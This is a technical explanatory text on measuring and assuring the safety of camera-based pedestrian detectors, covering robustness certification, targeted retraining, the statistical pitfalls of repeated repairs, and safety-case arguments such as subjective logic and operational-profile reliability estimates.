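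The proof applies to one image at a time. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, since its answer must change at some boundary. The certified output may also be wrong. If a detector overlooks a wheelchair user, the certificate may prove that no small change to the image would make the detector find them. Engineers therefore need ordinary labels to count the outputs that are both correct and certified.

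Certificates and attacks together bound a detector's worst-case performance. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians. If engineers can certify 700 of these detections for a given radius, and attacks within that radius remove 150 of the 950, then the detector would find between 700 and 800 pedestrians under the worst possible changes within that radius.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take when the input pixels vary within given limits. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the simplest version, which passes only each neuron's lower and upper limits from one layer to the next.

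A small example network has two input pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which may change by up to 0.1. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₁ + x₂, and both replace negative results with 0. The network's score is the second neuron's output minus the first's, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a score above 0.5 means "pedestrian".

1. The first pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
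2. The first neuron therefore lies between 0 and 0.3, and the second between 0.7 and 1.1.
3. The score is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is too low for a proof.

The method fails here because it combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other, although no single image produces both. The score can't actually fall below 0.6. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) explains how better tools reduce this error by bounding each neuron with a linear function of its inputs. Better tools also split the problem into cases. If the first neuron is on, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.6. If it is off, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. Both lower bounds exceed 0.5, so the proof succeeds. However, the number of cases doubles with each neuron that could be on or off.

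A method that needs less computation limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 1 and the score is 0.3 above the threshold, no input change smaller than 0.3 can push the score below the threshold. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a useless limit of about a million. LipSSD therefore keeps the constant at 1 in nearly all of its layers.

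### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. Engineers add random noise to the image, run the network, repeat this many times and take the most frequent answer. A small change to the image can shift the proportions of the answers only slightly, so a clear majority can't be overturned. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian at a given spot, the certified radius is

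radius = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

Here, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts that share into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The estimate of p comes from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Huang and colleagues call this a statistical guarantee, in contrast to a mathematical proof.

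The certificate covers the majority vote, not a single run of the network. A vote over 1,000 runs at 40 ms each takes 40 seconds, which is far too long for a moving car. More noise increases the certified radius if the majority stays the same, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 shifts a typical pixel by 64 brightness steps, which can easily hide a distant pedestrian.

For the edges of a box, engineers can use the median of the noisy runs instead of a majority vote. If the input changes by half of σ, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original runs. For example, if those percentiles for a box's left edge are pixels 412 and 418, the edge stays between them.

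### How far certificates reach for detectors

Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers. Lébé and colleagues attribute this to the calculation of box positions, the removal of duplicate boxes and the matching by IoU, and describe certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage. Their detector, LipSSD, has no certificate because they left the part that calculates box positions unconstrained. They note that researchers have already used Lipschitz constants to certify networks that label every pixel.

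The yearly competition for verification tools indicates their limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a test based on the detector YOLOv2, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. The test images measure 52 × 52 pixels, while an image of 960 × 540 pixels has about 190 times as many. The tools only had to prove that at least one box, before duplicates are removed, still reports the same object with sufficient confidence. In another test, the tools had up to eight minutes for each traffic-sign image, none larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

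The competition also included a network with 138 million weights, but some of the tasks for that network allowed only a single pixel to change. The difficulty of verification depends as much on the size of the permitted change as on the size of the network. The best tools ran on graphics processors and combined linear bounds with splitting into cases. One participant, NNV, also offers a sampling method that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

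The tools can give wrong results. Under the strictest rules, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from one tool. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not another because of rounding. The paper on the formally verified certifier also reports faults in earlier certifiers. A safety case that relies on a certificate therefore also needs evidence that the tool is sound and that its result holds on the car's processor.

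### Why a certified radius doesn't cover rain

A certificate for the pedestrian detector with a radius of 0.32 covers every pattern of change up to that size, including those no attacker has thought of. But a raindrop on the lens that alters 2,000 pixels by 50 brightness steps in all three colour channels produces a change of size √6,000 × 50/255 = 15.2, which is 47 times the radius. The certificate does not cover that image, even if the detector handles it easily.

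Engineers can instead define the permitted changes in physical terms. One set of tasks in the competition tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, a car at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres between frames. To prove robustness to rain, engineers would first need a formula that generates every realistic pattern of drops, and the proof would cover only the patterns that formula generates.

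Proofs are more useful where the inputs are few and have a clear meaning. The competition's aviation task uses 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can define a region of flight states and prove what the network will advise anywhere in it. Engineers can't describe images of pedestrians this way, so the evidence for rain, dirt and darkness has to come from tests.

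## Using the measurements to reduce defects

When tests reveal a weakness, engineers look for the cause, choose a remedy, retrain the detector and test it again, both on new images of the difficult condition and on everything it handled well before. They often repeat these steps several times, because a remedy can fail or cause new errors.

### Repairing missed pedestrians at dusk

In this invented example, a pedestrian detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 12% (48 of 400) at dusk. The 95% confidence interval for the dusk rate is 9% to 16%, so the difference between day and dusk is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

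Dusk combines dim light, a low sun and headlights, so engineers vary one of these at a time. They can start by darkening daytime images in small steps. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) created synthetic dark images with noise that matches the camera sensor's, and used them to measure how person detection changes with brightness. Their detector performed similarly on real and synthetic dark images.

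In the example, darkening alone raises the miss rate from 2% to 4%, but a bright sky behind the pedestrian raises it to 11%. Backlight is therefore the main triggering condition. Only 600 of the 50,000 pedestrians in the training data are backlit. The team checks the labels for those 600 and finds few errors.

Before paying for new recordings, the team trains copies of the detector with 150, 300 and all 600 of these pedestrians. The dusk miss rate falls with each increase, which suggests that more examples would help. If it had stayed the same, a better camera might have helped more.

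The team records 3,000 more backlit pedestrians, on streets that don't appear in its test sets, and continues training the finished detector on them. It then runs the old and new versions on the same test images:

| Test images | Pedestrians | Missed before | Missed after | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, new recordings | 400 | 40 | 24 | 26 | 10 |
| Day | 2,000 | 40 | 41 | 14 | 15 |
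| Night | 1,000 | 50 | 68 | 12 | 30 |

On the new dusk set, the miss rate falls from 10% with the old version to 6% with the new one. If both versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 26 to 10 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The team had noticed dusk because the old version did so poorly on the first dusk set, where it missed 12%. Part of that result was probably bad luck. Comparing 12% with 6% would have overstated the gain by half, as 6 percentage points instead of 4.

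At night, the miss rate rises from 5% to 6.8%, probably because the additional training used only backlit scenes. The team returns to the old version and repeats the training with earlier day and night images mixed in. Night misses then fall to 51, and the gain at dusk remains.

### Choosing a remedy

More images were the right remedy for backlight because the training data contained so few. Other findings call for other remedies, each with its own side effects:

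| Finding | Remedy | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain few examples of a condition. | Record or synthesise more. | Labels of the new images; misses in other conditions |
| The detector relies on the pavement. | Train on pedestrians with changed backgrounds. | Misses of half-hidden people, for whom context helps |
| The detector makes dangerous confusions. | Give these errors more weight in the loss. | False alarms and calibration |
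| Small disturbances cause misses. | Add disturbed or adversarial images to the training data. | Misses on clean images and under other disturbances |
| Confidence values are too high. | Recalibrate them. | Misses at the car's confidence threshold |
| Errors remain after retraining. | Add a monitor or narrow the ODD. | How often the system is still available |

Sämann and colleagues recommend many of these remedies but report no measured gains of their own, so a team has to test each one on its own detector. Test results can also help the team choose which remedies to try. In an example from *nn-dependability-kit*, a traffic-sign network was robust to artificial haze and fog but needed improvement for snow and for attacks with the fast gradient sign method, so adding more fog to its training images would probably achieve little.

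When several conditions need more data, engineers can give each a share of the new images in proportion to its failure rate. If a detector misses 12%, 6% and 2% of pedestrians in three conditions, those conditions receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the new images. A minimum share keeps conditions without failures in the data. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng et al., 2026) applies this rule to networks that plan a car's path from camera images. For one planner, recalculating the shares after every round gave a collision-free rate of 75.1%, compared with 72.3% for shares fixed after the first round and 69.1% for equal shares. The test used only 20 base scenes, so the 2.8-point difference between recalculated and fixed shares is weak evidence that recalculating helps.

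**Weighted losses** make some errors count more during training. Sämann and colleagues suggest this for pedestrians along the car's path. A common loss is −ln(q) if a pedestrian is present and −ln(1 − q) if not, where q is the detector's confidence. Suppose that engineers multiply the loss for real pedestrians by w, and that a pedestrian is present in a share p of similar-looking cases. The average loss is then lowest at

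q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of w = 1, the best confidence equals p, the probability of a pedestrian. With w = 5, a 20% chance of a pedestrian produces a confidence of 0.56, so the detector becomes badly overconfident. At a threshold of 0.6, an ideal detector trained with w = 5 draws the same boxes as an unweighted one at a threshold of 0.23, so the team could have had those boxes by lowering the threshold instead of retraining. The team should therefore compare the two detectors at thresholds that give the same number of false alarms.

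Weighting can still help a real network, which can't learn everything equally well. *GH-ESD* (2025) found that a network performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person, and gave similar training images more weight. This improved average precision and recall for bicycles, compared with fine-tuning on all bicycle images without weights.

**Recalibration** adjusts the network's confidence values without changing the network itself. In temperature scaling, engineers convert each confidence q to ln(q / (1 − q)), divide by a constant and convert the result back. Sämann and colleagues consider this method effective despite its simplicity. A constant of 1.585 turns 0.90 into 0.80. It also turns 0.65 into just under 0.60, so a car with a threshold of 0.6 will start to ignore boxes it used before unless engineers adjust the threshold at the same time.

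### Two projects with the Neural Network Dependability Kit

Sahu and colleagues describe two companies that used the toolbox's measurements during development in 2019 and 2020. One of them, ISSD in Ankara, was building the road-tunnel system mentioned earlier. Its detector lost almost all of its confidence when the developers disturbed the images, so they retrained it on images they had disturbed. The table shows the average loss of confidence in percent.

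| Detector | Gaussian noise | Poisson noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Snow | Haze | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv3 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| A: trained on tunnel images | 95 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| B: trained on tunnel and disturbed images | 93.8 | 93 | 93.2 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| C: version A, then trained on disturbed images | 92 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 92.5 | 94 |

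Retraining hardly helped, since even the best value is 92%. Sahu and colleagues describe one retrained version as more robust to weather and the other as more robust to hardware noise, but in their figures version C was better under every disturbance except snow. ISSD chose the version more robust to hardware noise because such noise can affect every camera in a tunnel, while snow and haze reach only those near the ends.

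On 32 minutes of test video, the finished system detected all 186 pedestrian events and raised 18 false alarms. The company's previous system, based on conventional image processing, missed 6 events and raised 32 false alarms. This comparison shows the benefit of replacing the old software with a neural network, but not how much the metrics contributed.

The other company, Ubotica in Dublin, was building a classifier to recognise diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Its developers measured which combinations of neurons the images activated, and found that this coverage fell in later training. They concluded that a smaller network might be enough, so they pruned 74% of the original, which more than halved its prediction time. But the smaller network recognised only 59.1% of diseased eyes, down from 63.0%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 77.0% to 76.9%, because the network became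 slightly more accurate on healthy eyes, which were much more common.

### Gains from retraining on discovered failures

More recent studies measured detection before and after targeted retraining. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to the dusk example, *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They converted 4,266 labelled daytime images into night scenes, reused the original bounding boxes and continued training two detectors on these images. They then tested the detectors on real night images and averaged the miss rate over nine false-alarm rates, from one per 100 images to one per image.

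| Images added in retraining | Pedestron | YOLO26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| Synthetic, from their own generator | 16% | 18% |
| The same, with some real night images | 14% | 17% |
| 4,000 real night images only | 14% | 16% |
| Synthetic, from CycleGAN-Turbo | 21% | 21% |
| Synthetic, from InstructPix2Pix | 37% | 29% |

The two other generators made detection worse. They sometimes distorted pedestrians or made them too dark to recognise, so the original boxes no longer fitted. George and colleagues had trained their own generator to keep pedestrians recognisable and in the right place.

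Pedestron trained on synthetic images and only about 850 real night images matched the result of training on the full set of real night images. But George and colleagues did not train it on the 850 real images alone, so it is unclear how much the synthetic ones contributed. They also give no daytime miss rate after retraining. Measuring it would require a different set of daytime images, because they made the synthetic images from the daytime validation images.

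A control experiment can change the conclusion drawn from a measurement. *UnrealEvent* (2026) describes a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of ordinary frames. After training on synthetic data, the detector had an average precision of 0.059 for pedestrians. Further training on 2,436 real images raised this to 0.356. However, a network trained from scratch on the same real images did equally well or slightly better, so the synthetic data contributed little or nothing.

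In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated much of the loop for a detector that locates road users in three dimensions. After each round, they selected the scenes with the worst results, and an AI agent added objects from the weakest categories to similar training scenes. Mean average precision rose from 39.8% to 44.2% after one round and 46.0% after three. The targeted images improved detection of bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, the three rarest categories. Recreating the whole training set synthetically used about twice as many synthetic frames but reached only 41.9% and made bicycle detection worse.

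Automation can also introduce label errors. When the agent planned all its edits in advance and couldn't check the results, 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions left the image unchanged but were still accepted. In one case, this added a bounding box to the training data for a pedestrian who wasn't in the image.

Retraining methods that raise the average by similar amounts can differ in how much they improve weak slices. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts examining a person detector found eight weak slices, such as infants and people inside vehicles. One more pass of training on similar images raised mean average precision from 0.754 to 0.788 or 0.785, depending on how the researchers selected the images. The selection method that reached 0.785 gave the best results on most of the slices.

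*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) reports that adding synthetic images to real ones improved runway detection by 6.65%. A network trained only on real images missed a runway in a night photograph, while every network trained with synthetic images detected it. This result is encouraging, but one photograph isn't enough to establish how often the networks miss runways at night.

### How repeated repairs can mislead

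A team that keeps using the same test set will eventually find a remedy that seems to work. Suppose it tries 20 useless remedies on 400 dusk pedestrians, and the true miss rate stays at 10%. If the results vary independently, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 7% on average. Yao and colleagues used the same 150 validation scenes to choose what to repair and to measure the improvement. They copied none of these scenes into the training data, but part of the improvement may still be specific to those scenes.

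Dividing the test data keeps part of it independent of development decisions. Luo and colleagues made every decision on 20 development scenes and kept 20 others sealed for the final test. A pedestrian-detection team can divide its streets or recording sessions the same way and log every use of the sealed set. If it changes the detector in response to a result on that set, it needs a new sealed set.

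Training can also improve a metric without improving what the metric is supposed to measure. Luo and colleagues trained planners to avoid pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle, and paired each such scene with an otherwise identical one without the pedestrian. When they left the scenes without pedestrians out of the training data, one planner's collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but its progress in those scenes fell from 67% to 22% because it had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there. A detector can similarly reduce its misses by drawing more boxes everywhere, so engineers should also count false alarms in matching scenes without pedestrians.

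Better plans on recorded images did not always produce safer driving. Retraining the AutoVLA planner raised the collision-free rate of its planned paths from 26% to 58%, but when it controlled a simulated car, the share of drives with pedestrian collisions rose from 36% to 75%. Two further rounds of training on simulated drives reduced that share to 12%. A team should therefore also test a repaired detector with the car's tracking and planning software.

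To protect other slices, engineers can set a maximum permitted loss for each slice before retraining. In the dusk example, one extra miss among 2,000 daytime pedestrians raises the miss rate by 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.6 points, which would satisfy a limit of 1 point. A test with only 60 wheelchair users is too small to show that the limit is met, even if the new version detects everyone the old one did. Engineers should also repeat earlier tests after every repair. When Luo and colleagues taught a planner to stop at stop signs, its collision-free rate with pedestrians fell from 77% to 67% after two rounds, then recovered to 73%.

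Chance also affects training, because the starting weights and the order of the images are usually random. Suppose the team trains the detector five times with the old data and five times with the new data. The dusk miss rates are 10%, 11%, 9%, 12% and 10% with the old data, and 6%, 8%, 7%, 9% and 7% with the new data. The average gain is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 4.7. With only one run of each, the team could have measured a gain anywhere from 0 to 6 points.

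An apparent improvement in a small road test can also be due to chance. In trials with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, Luo and colleagues' original planner passed safely in one of five attempts, and a retrained version did so in four of five. If the two were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur about 21% of the time.

### When retraining is no longer enough

Later rounds often bring smaller gains. Yao and colleagues gained 4.4 percentage points in the first round and 1.8 in the next two together. If the pedestrian detector still misses 7% of people at dusk and the permitted rate is 1%, a few more rounds may not close the gap.

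The team can instead exclude driving towards a low sun from the ODD. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its location, so it can recognise this condition without relying on the detector. The car could also drive more slowly. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance calculated earlier from about 23 metres to 10, which gives the detector more time to find someone. The team then has to measure the miss rate again for the distances and conditions that remain.

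Engineers can use the discovered cases to build a runtime monitor for failures that are harder to predict. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) grouped recorded failures into types and used these types to guide data collection and warn of new failures. On unfamiliar videos of car crashes, the monitor reached an F1 score of 78%, compared with 25% for a conventional video classifier. Its warnings came 0.61 seconds ahead on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 8.5 metres in that time. The car could not stop in that distance, so it would also need to slow down before the monitor raises an alarm.

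## Combining the measurements in a safety case

When further repairs bring little improvement, the team has to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. No single measurement is enough, because a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 may come only from images of sunny days, and full coverage is of little use if nobody has counted the misses. A safety case connects these results. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence that an assessor can check, such as a test report.

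### From the top claim to the metrics

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, for the reasoning that divides them, for assumptions and for evidence. *nn-dependability-kit* uses such a tree to link its metrics to one top claim, that the network functions correctly. It divides this claim by phase of the product's life:

| Phase | Claim | Evidence |
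|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The labels are correct. | No metric named |
| | The data cover all operating scenarios. | Pairwise coverage |
| Training and validation | Engineers understand the network's decisions. | Interpretation precision, occlusion sensitivity |
| | The network is correct often enough. | Performance in each scenario |
| Testing and generalisation | The network performs well on test images. | Standard performance measures |
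| | It withstands known disturbances. | Loss of confidence on disturbed images |
| | It obeys rules that engineers can state formally. | Formal verification |
| Operation | The system warns when a decision has no support in the training data. | Activation monitor |

In the toolbox's verification example, a network selects which detected vehicle the car should follow. The network has ten input slots, and if only the first eight contain a vehicle, it must not select slot nine or ten. Engineers can write this rule as a few inequalities and try to prove that the network obeys it, which they can't do for a requirement like "recognises pedestrians".

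Most of the other evidence is weaker than the claim it supports. Full pairwise coverage, for example, doesn't show that the data cover all scenarios, because the list of conditions may be incomplete. The tree also assumes that the hardware and software have no faults, so the measurements of flipped bits need a separate branch. The claim "functions correctly" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a permitted miss rate.

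### Four categories of evidence

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from a more precise claim. His pedestrian detector has to find each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision. Engineers have to replace each of these terms with a number. He then sorts the evidence into four categories:

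1. **Direct measurement of the failure rate.** The team tests the detector on representative images and compares the result with the target.
2. **Evaluation of insufficiencies.** The team looks for particular weaknesses, for example with disturbed images, slices or heatmaps.
3. **Operation-time measures.** Monitors, plausibility checks and other sensors catch some of the remaining errors on the road.
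4. **Design-time measures.** The team improves the training data or the network, or narrows the ODD.

The evidence needed in one category depends on the evidence in the others. Suppose the car is allowed to overlook at most one pedestrian in 10,000 and the detector misses one in 1,000. A radar check then has to catch at least 90% of the misses, a share that Burton calls the *diagnostic coverage*. Suppose also that 700 of every 1,000 misses happen by day and 300 at dusk. If the radar catches 95% of the daytime misses but only half of those at dusk, 185 remain (35 by day and 150 at dusk). The diagnostic coverage is then 81.5%, below the required 90%, even though the radar meets that requirement by day. Burton therefore requires a separate argument for each class of error.

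Burton also lists the measures available for each class. For misses caused by poor generalisation, a team can balance the training data and compare the detector's output with other sensors. For false alarms caused by a change in the surroundings, he lists only a monitor for unfamiliar inputs and no design-time measure. For some wrong classifications he lists no monitor, so the team has to rely on training alone. The analysis is qualitative and includes no measured effects. Burton concedes that inferring the real failure rate from the evidence still takes a "leap of faith".

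### Evidence about other evidence

Some metrics support a claim about the detector, while others show whether engineers can trust a result. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a method that keeps these two arguments apart. The safety argument links claims to evidence, and a confidence argument examines the context, the evidence and the inference. For the claim that the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at dusk, assessors could ask:

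- **Context:** Does the team's definition of dusk match the light in which the car will drive?
- **Evidence:** Are the labels correct, and are the test images really new to the network?
- **Inference:** Does a low miss rate on single images mean that the car will brake in time?

All four classes of metric can contribute to both arguments:

| Class | Supports a claim about the system | Supports trust in other evidence |
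|---|---|---|
| Data-based | The training data include the conditions in the ODD. | Coverage, label errors and leakage in the test set show how far to trust the miss rate. |
| Architecture-based | Boxes arrive in time, and few hardware faults corrupt them. | The correlation between two detectors' misses shows whether a calculation may treat them as independent. |
| Network-based | A monitor catches a known share of errors. | The mutation score shows whether the test set can reveal certain faults. |
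| Test-based | The miss rate meets its target overall, on slices and on disturbed images. | A comparison of real and artificial snow shows how far to trust the artificial images. |

Good results in the right-hand column can't make up for poor results in the left-hand one. If the detector misses 12% of pedestrians at dusk, excellent labels only make the team more certain of that miss rate. Neuron coverage appears in neither column because experiments so far give little reason to trust a test set more when its neuron coverage is high.

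### Subjective logic

Subjective logic is a way to calculate with such degrees of trust. It describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: *belief* that the claim is true, *disbelief*, and *uncertainty*, which is the part that the evidence leaves open. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

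uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 added to the number of pedestrians is a convention that keeps the uncertainty high when there is little evidence. If the detector finds 990 of 1,000 pedestrians, belief is 990/1,002 = 0.988, disbelief is 0.010 and uncertainty is 0.002. If it finds 99 of 100, uncertainty is 0.020.

These numbers are based on full trust in the labels and the test set. If engineers trust them only to a degree of 0.9, they apply trust discounting, which multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.9 and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. Belief falls to 0.889, disbelief falls to 0.009, and uncertainty rises to 0.102.

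Solving the uncertainty formula for the number of observations at an uncertainty of 0.102 gives 2/0.102 − 2, or about 18, so the discount has reduced 1,000 pedestrians to the equivalent of 18. A test with a million pedestrians would also end up at 18. This is partly reasonable, since more images with equally unreliable labels don't solve the problem. But the result depends almost entirely on the 0.9, which in practice may be someone's guess.

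Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the method to a network that recognises German traffic signs, to assess how reliably it finds the signs for construction sites, where a motorway autopilot should hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480 such signs, a recall of 98%.

| Evidence included | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| Number of test images | 0.956 to 0.991 |
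| The same, discounted for calibration | 0.94 to 0.994 |
| The same, discounted for data coverage of 99% | lower end 0.91 |
| The same, discounted for data coverage of 90% | lower end 0.70 |

They recommend assuming a recall of at most 94% instead of 98%. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary by their institute, Fraunhofer IKS, gives about 95%. They assumed the coverage values, rather than measuring them on the data set, to see how strongly coverage affects the result. The paper misprints the uncertainty about calibration as 0.0002. Its formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004, but correcting the value hardly changes the interval.

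The discount for calibration is hard to justify. Herd and Burton reason that a badly calibrated network may misclassify signs and so distort the recall. But recall compares the network's predictions with the labels, so any misclassified signs are already counted among the ten misses. Doubts about the labels would be a better reason for a discount.

Trust discounting also represents every doubt as a lack of knowledge, even when engineers know the direction of the error. If near-duplicates of training images in the test set have inflated the recall, the team should remove them and test again, because a discount would only widen the interval. Herd and Burton acknowledge that experiments still have to show how well their intervals reflect the real statistical uncertainty.

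*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) applies subjective logic to safety requirements. It covers how a metric relates to a requirement, how to choose the target value, and how much confidence to place in the result. For the pedestrian detector, this would mean forming one opinion on whether the miss rate meets its target and another on whether meeting the target prevents collisions.

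### When a step in the argument is missing

Numbers attached to an argument can be misleading if its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. In their paper on logically sound arguments, Cheng and colleagues showed this with a detector whose boxes are sometimes too small. Their remedy is a program that makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, the largest factors needed in their small illustration. They wanted to conclude that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians in the ODD, and began with two premises:

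- **E1:** Whatever holds for the training data also holds in the ODD.
- **E2:** In the training data, the enlarged box always covers the labelled box.

They translated both premises into formal logic and tried to derive the conclusion with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The derivation failed, because E2 is about labels and the conclusion is about people. If an annotator cut off a pedestrian's outstretched arm, the enlarged box might cover the whole label but not the arm. The proof succeeded only after they added two more premises:

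- **E3:** In the training data, the label always contains the whole pedestrian.
- **E4:** If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

E4 is a mathematical fact that the program needed to complete the proof, but E3 is a claim about the data and has to be checked. Earlier work had combined confidence values using Dempster–Shafer theory, a forerunner of subjective logic. Given 100% confidence in E1 and E2, such a calculation could give 100% confidence in the conclusion even though it doesn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore regard the combined value as an upper bound at best.

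Suppose a team has 95% confidence in each of E1 and E2. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Adding E3 with 80% confidence lowers the result to 72%, so the team would report higher confidence by leaving E3 out. Trust discounting has the same problem, since engineers can discount only for doubts they have listed.

A valid proof isn't enough either, because its premises can be false. E1 is false for any real training set, and Cheng and colleagues themselves call it an extremely strong condition. A proof that relies on it doesn't cover a person in a bear costume. It makes sense to first use logic to find missing premises, such as E3, and then measure how far each premise holds. *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Burton and Zacchi, 2024) combines logic and measurement by using subjective logic to express safety contracts, which state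 what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold.

### Reliability under the expected operating conditions

E1 could be replaced by a weaker premise, an estimate of how often the network will fail in the conditions it will actually meet. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base such an estimate on the *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each possible input during use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

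λ = Σ Op<sub>i</sub> × λ<sub>i</sub>

Here, λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, Op<sub>i</sub> is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. For three cells with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and error shares of 0.1%, 0.4% and 2%, λ is 0.0007 + 0.0010 + 0.0010 = 0.27%, and the third cell contributes as much as the second, which is five times as common.

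The cells must be so small that all inputs in one cell have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues estimate Op<sub>i</sub> from recorded data. To estimate λ<sub>i</sub>, they generate random inputs within the cell and count the errors, so the method combines ordinary testing with a robustness test around each data point. It depends on several assumptions, which the right-hand column applies to the pedestrian detector:

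| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are never very close together, and the data show how far apart they are. | A distant pedestrian and a post may differ in only a few pixels. |
| Each cell therefore has one correct label. | The estimated distance is too large, so some cells contain both pedestrians and posts. |
| The data reflect the operational profile. | The team deliberately collected extra night images. |
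| In every cell, the network does better than random guessing. | It misses everyone in a bulky costume. |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely. | Rain changes pixels in patterns, not at random. |
| The estimates for different cells are independent. | Low sun causes misses in many cells at once. |
| For images, the choice of cells to test is the main source of uncertainty. | The estimated frequency of rare scenes is far off. |

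Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the data often don't match the operational profile, because developers collect balanced datasets, and that independence is hard to justify in practice.

They first tried the method on an artificial problem set by the train maker Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. With 62,500 cells, they estimated a failure probability of 0.49%, although the network had misclassified 1.8% of the test points. If the test points reflect the operational profile, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the better estimate.

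The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the difference. When a cell contains no labelled point, Dong and colleagues take the network's own majority answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there. The published upper bound is also doubtful, because it is only 0.001 percentage points above the estimate, while their formula gives 0.88% with the variance they report.

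Dividing all possible images into cells is infeasible because each image has so many pixels. In their main case study, Dong and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. They used a second network to compress each camera image into eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from these numbers, and tested a random sample of small regions around images. They published the results as curves, without stating a final failure rate. The estimates settled as the number of tested regions grew, and training against adversarial images lowered the estimated failure probability. Weighting by operational profile made little difference because the profile was fairly even.

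The same kind of training was less successful on a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of sign. It reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. Their estimates cover only correct classification, and they leave bounding-box position, timing and tracking for later work, so the method can't yet support the claim that a car will detect a pedestrian in time.

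### Use in projects and by authorities

Published guidance tends to specify what a safety case must argue and leave the metrics and thresholds to the developer. One example is AMLAS, the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. As *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains, AMLAS builds the safety case stage by stage through a network's development. It stresses that safety claims only make sense for a particular system and its surroundings. A team could use data coverage as evidence in the data stage and miss rates in the verification stage, but the team still has to justify its target values.

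UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American organisation UL, also requires a safety case. Its third edition appeared in March 2023. The standard uses *safety performance indicators*, which are metrics with a threshold that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose a carmaker claims that its cars first detect a pedestrian inside the stopping distance in at most one of 10,000 encounters. If recordings from the fleet show three in 10,000, the claim is false, and the carmaker has to correct the system or the safety case. This is a good use of the metrics because it tests the argument against real traffic and not only against data available before release.

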